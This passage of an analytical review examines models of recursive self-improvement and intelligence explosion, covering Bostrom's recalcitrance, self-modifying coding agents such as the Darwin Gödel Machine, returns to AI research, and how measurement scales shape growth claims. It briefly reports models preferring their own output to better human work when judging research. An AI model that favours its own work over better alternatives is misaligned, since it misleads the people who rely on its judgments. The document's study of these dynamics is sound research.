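The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the same term in a different ratio. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

*rate of change of I = O / R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence and *O* is the design effort that goes into improving it, weighted by quality. That effort can come from the system itself, its developers and the rest of the world. *R*, the recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. Muehlhauser and Salamon's ratio gives a level of intelligence, whereas Bostrom's gives the speed at which that level rises.

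Thorstad reports that intelligence in Bostrom's model can double in 7.5 months, rise a thousandfold within 17.9 months and become infinite at 18. These figures assume that the outside effort stays fixed at 1 and that the system's own effort equals its intelligence, which also starts at 1, so the total effort is *O* = 1 + *I*. They also assume that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, starting from a level at which the outside effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months.

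The assumption about recalcitrance makes a large difference. In every row of the table below, the system starts at the same speed and contributes to its own improvement in the same way.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

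The three cases reach the first doubling less than eight months apart. In all of them, a more intelligent system puts more effort into improving itself, but in the last row the difficulty grows almost as fast as the effort, so intelligence ends up rising by about the same amount every year.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives too little support for growth assumptions this strong. Bostrom considers it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence will take at most months or years. Thorstad thinks research is usually like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because the easy ones are caught first and each catch takes longer than the last. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rose in both drug and chip research. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept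 improving at the pace of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it with far more labour and capital.

Rapid growth in the past is not enough to answer this question. Thorstad mentions a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would have become infinite by 2026 if its hyperbolic growth had continued, but the growth slowed.

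Recalcitrance might behave differently in AI research than in drug and chip development, at least for a while, so those fields do not show what happens in AI. But Bostrom still needs to provide evidence about AI research, because his ratio does not. Researchers cannot observe recalcitrance directly and can only estimate it by dividing the effort by the progress it brought, so any past rate of progress fits the equation. Predicting progress requires a separate reason to think that recalcitrance will rise or fall.

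### Agents that rewrite their own code

Recent experiments let researchers vary some of these inputs separately. They build on Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which describes a theoretical program that searches for a proof that a change to its own code would be beneficial and makes the change once it finds one. In practice, such proofs can almost never be found.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* replaces the proofs with tests. Each agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, or harness, which is the code around the model that contains the agent's instructions, tools and working procedure. The model that wrote the changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

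In each of 80 rounds, a fixed rule picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high test scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The resulting child takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. That agent had acquired more precise editing tools and made several attempts at a problem before picking the best. The underlying model stayed the same and only the scaffold around it changed, so it is open to dispute whether the result counts as a new "self".

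Two control experiments show where the gains came from. In one, the first agent wrote every modification, so the agent making the improvements never improved. Scores rose early on and then nearly levelled off, which fits Yudkowsky's view that the capacity to improve must itself improve. The other experiment removed the archive, so each agent could build only on the latest version, and this also did worse than the full system. The full system could return to old agents and develop unpromising ones, and its best agent descended from two that had scored lower than their parents. Part of the progress therefore came from a simple, fixed rule, something like natural selection.

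The evolved scaffold also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the problems with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and the result would have been hard to predict from the arrival of a newer model alone.

None of this shows that the highest-scoring agents were the best improvers, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine of Wang and colleagues chooses parents by the pooled results of whole lineages. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent a batch of tests immediately, even if it fails nine in a row while a more promising older agent waits.

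The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started from an agent that solved 40 percent of 60 SWE-bench problems, and each had a budget of 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 34 problems (56.7 percent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32 (53.3 percent), a very small difference. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used far less computing time, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, but some of that saving came from running tests and modifications in parallel, not from choosing better parents. In a longer run on all 500 problems, with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent.

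The evidence that pooling predicts potential better than scores do is also somewhat uneven. On SWE-bench, pooling's correlation with potential is 0.78 when agents with more test results count more. When every agent counts equally, it drops to 0.51, not much higher than the 0.41 and 0.44 of the two methods that rely on scores. On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, equal weighting raises pooling's correlation from 0.63 to 0.87.

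To save money, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the modifications on SWE-bench and the smaller GPT-5 mini to take the tests, which further complicates the comparison. The agent that took the tests had the same scaffold as the agent that produced the child but a different model, so the difference in models could explain part of the mismatch between scores and potential. Even so, a company would face the same problem if it judged its systems by one model's test scores and did its research with another.

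### Separating the improver from the performer

Outside coding, there is even less reason to expect the best performers to be the best improvers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that gets better at writing poetry will not necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

Their system, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore gives each agent two parts. A task agent does the work that the test measures, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. To measure a meta agent's ability, Zhang and colleagues freeze it, let it generate up to 50 new task agents, and record how much better the best of these is than the one it started with. This is close to measuring Chalmers's *G′* with a limit on the number of attempts, although it measures the task agents' performance rather than their ability to create successors.

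They first let the system evolve on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing reward functions, which are the scoring rules that a simulated robot learns from. They then moved the evolved parts, separately and together, to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 would mean that the agent went from grading every solution incorrectly to grading every solution correctly.

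| Evolved parts that the new system started with | Median gain on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Before the 50 attempts, the system with no evolved parts and the system with both had the same median test score, zero. Yet one produced much better successors and the other produced none. This is stronger evidence than a weak correlation, because systems with equal median scores differed greatly in their ability to improve.

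The original task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain of 0.62 came simply from correcting the format. Zhang and colleagues also ran each condition only five times, and with the task agent alone the 95 percent interval for the median gain ran from 0 to 0.56.

A better improver also seems to have helped more with speed than with the final result. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, with the meta agent now free to change. The system reached 0.64 when it started from the evolved parts and 0.61 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. They say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

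The language model was frozen here too, so the improvement in the evolved meta agents did not come from a more intelligent model. Among other things, they had acquired code for tracking results and a memory that lasted across generations. One stored note records that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while generation 64 was better balanced, and suggests combining the two. Such records are useful in almost any research, however intelligent the researcher.

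Other successors from 2026 also work on the process of improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI as improving its exploration policy while leaving the coding agent unchanged. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares agents that attempted the same task to identify which traits are worth passing on.

All these systems also depend on a test that people chose. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all describe improving a system against a fixed outside standard. The improvement is strongest where checking is most reliable, as with computer-checked proofs. They also report that without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. The test selects among changes, as natural selection does in evolution. A more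 intelligent model may suggest better changes, but if nothing reliably separates the good ones from the bad, the next generation won't necessarily be better.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Much of the work of improving an AI system has no such test, including planning a study and deciding which of its findings matter. The research group Epoch AI has compared models' performance on this kind of work with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's staff gave the models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's work.

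*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tied for first on the index at the time, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two models each averaged 65 percent on the tasks.

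In November the pattern was reversed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions, which were roughly tied on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On every task, all six models in the study fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Models with similar scores on a single index can therefore differ greatly in how much useful work they do. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the benchmarks. But the study covers few tasks, and some of them, such as graphic design, are not research. And Epoch's staff study AI systems rather than build them, so a 17-point lead on their work doesn't measure which model would build the better successor.

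The models' specific failings may matter more for the loop than the averages. On the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the coding experiments, an outside test would have overridden that preference. A system that had to choose its own successor without such a test might reject the better candidate.

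## Speed, numbers, efficiency and intelligence as candidates for the quantity

A new AI model that is no more intelligent than the old one can still speed up AI research if it works faster or if the laboratory can run more copies of it. Speed, the number of AI systems doing research and computational efficiency are therefore candidates for the quantity that feeds back on itself. Recent models of recursive self-improvement use them partly because they are easier to measure than intelligence.

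### Speed

Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes this happen. After two years the systems think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

Speed feeds back on itself because the researchers run on the machines they are improving. As speed grows, the researchers do more research per calendar year, though their abilities stay the same. Speed doubles infinitely many times within four years.

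*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes this series from a text that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The series simplifies an older model from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). That model uses different numbers, and the research community grows in it rather than each researcher's speed.

Solomonoff assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years as long as only people do the research. A fixed yearly budget pays for machines that each match a human scientist. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years, and the same budget buys new scientists faster and faster. In Solomonoff's example, the budget is $10 million a year, and at the start $100 million would buy as many artificial scientists as there are human ones. The number of researchers goes to infinity in about 11 years. With ten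 times the budget this takes less than five years, and with a tenth of it a little over 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop applying, but still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

Both models assume that every doubling requires the same amount of research. If each one required 50 percent more than the last, the doublings in the simple series would take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years. If each required twice as much research as the last, the researchers' greater speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would take two years. If each required more than twice as much, each doubling would take longer than the last.

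Hutter distinguishes a *speed explosion*, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, and one can happen without the other. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software. If its computers get faster, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so the only change they notice is that the real world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. They make the same discoveries as before, but sooner by our clocks. If the speed rises hyperbolically, their endless future fits into a finite stretch of our time, but none of them becomes more intelligent.

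The result is less clear-cut if only the inhabitants speed up. They have more time to think about each thing they observe, which should improve their decisions. But new information arrives more slowly by their own clocks, and there may be a limit to how much they can learn from it by thinking longer. The same applies to an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster while its experiments take as long as before.

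*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Toby Walsh's objection that no amount of extra speed would enable a dog to beat a decent human at chess. This is a good reply to the view that intelligence is just speed, but it is weaker against the speed loop, which only needs researchers who are already good enough to find the next speed-up. Some programs also turn extra speed into better decisions. Hutter notes that many of them give better answers the longer they run, although on complex learning problems they tend to level off short of the best answer.

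### More AI researchers

A laboratory can also use its computing power to run more AI researchers instead of faster ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands of human ones. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models generate about 500,000 tokens on average on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

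The number of AI researchers feeds back on itself because additional researchers can find ways to run still more, either by providing more chips or by getting more work out of each chip. More researchers can do more work in parallel, but how much this helps depends on whether the work can be divided and whether quantity can make up for quality.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that more researchers can always make up for lower quality. The standard economic model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. Hutter has a similar doubt about the virtual world. If extra computing power only adds inhabitants, each one's intelligence stays bounded, though a larger society may invent things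 faster. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but it isn't obvious that colonies keep getting more intelligent as they grow.

Solomonoff expected a machine with *n* times the capacity to do much more than *n* times as much science. He reasoned that people can share ideas only through the narrow channel of speech, whereas the parts of one large machine would have full access to one another.

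### Efficiency and Jones's law

With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers can rise only if each one needs less computing power. Computational efficiency is therefore the natural quantity for a loop that runs on software alone, and most current models use it. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)*

Here *A* is the level of technology, in this case efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* is a constant unrelated to Chalmers's δ. The exponent *λ* (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour rises by one percent. In Jones's law, λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some work. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress. The positive number *β* (beta) represents how much harder ideas get to find once people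 have found the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *δ · L^λ · A^(−β)*. If the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate falls as technology advances. With β at 0.5, it halves every time *A* quadruples. Jones suggested that population growth had offset this in the past. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms show the same diminishing returns, so a fixed number of human researchers would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

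AI changes this because efficiency now supplies labour. If *C* is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then *L = C · A*, since doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Replacing *L* with *C · A* in Jones's law gives

*Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)*

With *C* fixed, this is *Ȧ = kAʳ* again, where *r* = 1 + λ − β. The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if the labour gained from each improvement more than makes up for the next one being harder to find.

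If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.3. When efficiency doubles, AI labour doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The growth rate ends up 1.23 times as high, so the next doubling takes 81 percent as long as the last. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.8, *r* is 0.7. The extra labour then multiplies the growth rate by only 1.41, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 1.74, so the next doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last.

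In the table below, the first doubling always takes a year.

| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Fifth | 27.6 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| All ten together | 30 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. They could take five years or thirty, depending on the difference between two numbers that nobody has measured precisely.

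### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, the "returns to research effort", instead of *r*. This ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. It is above 1 exactly when *r* is, but the values differ. The ratio is 1.6 where *r* is 1.3 in the example above, and 0.625 where *r* is 0.7.

Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Ho and Whitfill.

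| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, from four sources | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes from such evidence that a software loop would have a roughly even chance of accelerating progress.

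Chan and colleagues work out what such returns would mean if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is above the limit of 1 in Jones's law. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which fits Solomonoff's optimism better than the usual worry about duplicated work. But the conclusion doesn't depend on λ being above 1. If λ were 1 and the ratio λ/β stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

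The ratio itself is less certain. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who publish papers in each area, so the result depends on how they define the areas. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true returns could be higher. They could also be lower, because computing power grew very quickly in the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to research may be due to bigger computers. Economists have also mostly checked equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in these scenarios.

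### Labour and intelligence

Even returns well above 1 would describe only growth in research labour, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "labour explosion". The paper suggests that the model is still useful as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could at any point work on becoming more intelligent instead of cheaper to run, and presumably would whenever that led to faster progress. If growth in labour is enough for an explosion, adding growth in intelligence should make it faster.

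That seems right if AI systems can do every part of the research, as *L = C · A* assumes. Tadepalli drops this assumption by dividing AI research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on such a task with a given amount of computing power. The tasks that still need people eventually hold up the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on one task can make up for delays on another, unlimited efficiency would raise research output about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90 percent of them. Efficiency gains could not raise output beyond these limits until AI could do more of the tasks.

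Gains in capability alone are not enough either, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks. If a laboratory has 1,000 people and chips that can do the work of 3,000, it gets at most the work of 4,000 researchers, no matter how many tasks its AI systems learn to do.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate that probability.

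More research labour also does not necessarily lead to more intelligent systems. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) links the two by also assuming that intelligence rises without limit as effective compute rises. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so under this assumption an explosion in efficiency would bring an explosion in intelligence.

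*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to doubt this. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. On problems without such a check, current kinds of AI systems might stop improving at some level even with unlimited computing power. If so, efficiency could explode while some abilities, such as choosing a good research question, stayed much the same.

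In 2012, Hutter judged an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible, even with better algorithms. Since then, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700. But computing resources were also growing quickly, and it is unclear how much algorithms would have improved on a fixed stock of chips.

### Efficiency at different scales

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms made the initial training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main innovations from that period and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

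They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM was a standard neural network design for language models until researchers introduced the Transformer, which today's language models use, in 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives an early form of the Transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations they included together add a factor of only 2.6.

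These factors multiply to about 3,360. The two innovations whose benefit depends on scale account for 88 percent of that gain, counted in doublings. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain might be just 20-fold.

So *A* has no single value, because it depends on the scale and on the older algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers of a newer type, which use only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

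If computing power stopped growing, the efficiency already gained would remain. A Transformer at the scale of 2023 would still be hundreds of times more efficient than an LSTM. But that advantage would stop growing, and researchers would have to find every further gain at the scale they already had. They might also overlook some good ideas, because an innovation that helps only at large scale can look unimpressive in small experiments.

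How efficiency is measured makes a big difference to the estimated returns. Tadepalli pools four estimates of how fast efficiency grows, expressed as logarithmic rates, so that 0.69 means doubling every year. The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling cost of running models, and the lowest, 0.09, counts only the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues found equally useful at every scale. Research staff grew at a rate of about 0.86. Dividing the highest and lowest estimates by that rate gives returns of 1.36 and 0.10. The 0.10 is surely too pessimistic, since switching to Transformers would have brought a large gain on fixed chips too. But that gain would have come only once, instead of growing each year as it did when companies kept buying more chips.

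The extrapolation is also uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the 352-fold advantage depends heavily on how LSTMs would behave at much larger sizes. The experiments did not test the effect of better training data. The study also covers nothing after 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error.

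The equation *L = C · A* requires the efficiency of running AI researchers, but most published estimates of the returns use the efficiency of training. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training produces more capable systems rather than more of them. Using training efficiency in the equation therefore works only if each gain in capability is equivalent to a proportionate number of extra researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, a gain in capability is equivalent to more extra researchers than the equation assumes, and the returns are higher than the estimates suggest.

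Even the cost of running models falls at different rates. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level and the test, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of the drop.

### Capability and learning efficiency

Good's 1965 argument was about intelligence, a word that covers at least two quantities. One is capability, or what a system can do. The other is learning efficiency, or how little input it needs to learn something new. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* attributes the second view to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of capabilities efficiently. Intelligence would then be measured as capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, computation and any knowledge the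 designers built in.

Suppose one system solves 90 out of 100 varied tasks after training on a billion examples, and another solves 60 after training on a million. The first is more capable, but if both have the same computation and built-in knowledge, the second is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense of learning efficiency. A company can therefore make its systems more capable and raise their test scores by buying more data and chips, without making them any better at learning.

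The two quantities also feed back into the start of the loop in different ways. Capability does so by letting AI take over more of the research. Tadepalli estimates how quickly this happens from the *time horizon* measured by the nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If task lengths in AI research are distributed as they are in METR's tests, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That is a large assumption, because Tadepalli estimates the distribution from only the 96 METR tasks that skilled professionals were timed on, and some research may be hard for reasons unrelated to its length.

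Learning efficiency would probably matter most where experiments are scarce, because a system that learns more from each result needs fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion, even if it starts with no more knowledge than its predecessor. None of the models above includes this effect separately.

Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) looks rather like Chollet's measure with computation as the only input, since it rises when training reaches the same capability with less computation. Under Chollet's definition, an efficiency explosion would therefore be at least partly an intelligence explosion. But the two measures match only roughly. A training method that halved the computation by using twice as much data would raise *A* without clearly making the system a more efficient learner. *A* also describes how efficiently the developers' training method produces a model, and the finished model may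 learn new things no faster than the old one.

Capability may also have a ceiling. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and his formal version gives every agent a score between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which no computer can run, so real systems can only approach it. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a player that never made a mistake could become faster but not more intelligent. The real world is much richer, and Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale, but does not rule it out. Near the top, a small increase in the score might hardly matter, or it might decide which of two competing agents survives.

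## Which conclusions survive a change of scale

On Hutter's scale from 0 to 1, no system can be twice as intelligent as one that scores 0.6. Replacing every score *s* with *s*/(1 − *s*) would keep the systems in the same order but move the top of the scale from 1 to infinity, which would allow any number of doublings without any change in the systems themselves. So whether a quantity explodes depends partly on what AI systems do and partly on how people assign numbers to them.

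### Rankings and ratings

An ordinal measure only ranks systems, so it shows that one is better than another but not by how much. A cardinal measure also shows the size of the gap. Growth rates and elasticities need a cardinal measure, because percentage changes cannot be calculated from a ranking.

Chess players can be ranked well, and there are at least two natural ways to turn the ranking into numbers. The usual one is the Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player, ignoring draws. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, adjusted to match an older rating system. On the basic measure, the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other.

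Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning, while its probability of winning levels off. The "merely linear" improvement that some papers have used to contrast chess with other fields is linear only in Elo.

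Elo also has no meaningful zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a player who rises from 1,500 to 1,650 has not become 10 percent better in any useful sense. Percentages do make sense for strength, because doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent.

### What rescaling does to a growth curve

In models of recursive self-improvement, exponential growth in the quantity *A* is linear growth in log *A*. If *A* doubles every year, its logarithm to base 2 rises by 1 every year.

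Other changes of scale alter the elasticity *r* in *Ȧ = kAʳ*. Suppose one researcher measures *A* and another measures *B = Aᵐ*, where *m* is a positive number. For example, *m* is 2 if *B* quadruples whenever *A* doubles. The growth rate of *B* is then *m* times the growth rate of *A*, which is *kAʳ⁻¹*. Writing this in terms of *B* and multiplying by *B* gives

*Ḃ = mk · B^(1 + (r − 1)/m)*

If *r* is 1.4 for *A*, the exponent for *B* is 1.2 when *m* is 2 and 1.8 when *m* is ½. If *r* is 0.6, the exponents for *B* are 0.8 and 0.2. Two careful researchers could therefore report very different values of *r* for the same history. But they would agree on whether it is above 1, because dividing *r* − 1 by a positive *m* doesn't change its sign.

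Taking logarithms can change even whether the growth rate rises or falls. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure, *A*, that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, *A* would grow roughly as *e* raised to the power 0.05*t*², where *t* is the number of months. Its growth rate would keep rising, as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The logarithm of *A* is 0.05*t*², and its growth rate keeps falling, from about 17 percent a month after one year to about 8 percent a month after two.

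### Why a singularity is harder to remove

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a finite-time singularity survives far more changes of scale. It calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. For example, *A* is similar to both log *A* and *A²*. If one of two similar measures has a finite-time singularity, the other has one at the same moment.

This is because a change of scale relabels the levels a system passes through but not the dates on which it passes them. The table below shows this for the hyperbolic stock from the first section. The stock's base-2 logarithm is the number of times it has doubled so far. The measure in the last column is not similar to the other two.

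| Year | *A* | Doublings so far | 1 − 1/*A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 75% |
| 17.5 | 8 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 20 | No finite value | No finite value | 100% |

The number of doublings rises much more slowly than *A*, but it also passes every finite level before year 20. The last measure has a ceiling of 100 percent, which it reaches by rising steadily at 5 percentage points a year.

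Super-exponential growth, which eventually overtakes every exponential, is less robust to a change of scale. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one adds to *A* at a rate proportional to log *A* because they learn a little from one another. Then *Ȧ* is proportional to *A* log *A*, and *A* grows as an exponential of an exponential. That is super-exponential, but log *A* grows only exponentially, and log log *A* grows linearly. None of the three reaches infinity in finite time.

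So "the growth is heading for a singularity" means the same thing on all similar scales, whereas "the growth is super-exponential" may not. But the more robust claim is also much harder to test. Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on how *Ȧ* responds to *A* at every level up to infinity, and researchers can only measure this response at levels that AI systems have already reached. An elasticity above 1 over that range is some evidence for a singularity if one assumes that the elasticity will stay the same, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that assumption.

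### Reliability and METR's time horizon

The last column of the table has a practical interpretation if *A* is the average number of tasks that a system attempts for each one it fails. Engineers use a similar measure, the mean time between failures. The system's success rate is then 1 − 1/*A*, so a system that fails one task in four has an *A* of 4 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the success rate reaches 100 percent in year 20, *A* becomes infinite in the same year, but only because the system has stopped making mistakes at this kind of task.

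*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates and disappears in others.

The choice of scale affects how people read ordinary progress reports. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help in March and October 2026. The table compares two groups of tasks, split by how long they would take a person.

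| Measure of progress, March to October | Two to four hours | Four to eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 23% to 46% | 13% to 35% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23 | 22 |
| Rise in success rate | 2.0-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Rise in odds of success | 2.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Rise in tasks per failure | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |

The agents improved more on the longer tasks if one compares success rates or odds as ratios, but slightly more on the shorter tasks if one compares percentage points or tasks per failure. All four comparisons use the same data, so the answer to "Where is progress fastest?" depends on the scale.

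METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is rather like a mean time between failures. A system with an 8-hour horizon completes 50 percent of 8-hour tasks. If it is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, doubling its horizon to 16 hours raises its success rate on those tasks to 71 percent, and two more doublings raise it to 84 and then 92 percent. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at tasks of this kind, of any length. It could still be bad at other things, such as learning from few examples, and a different system might do the same tasks with far less computation.

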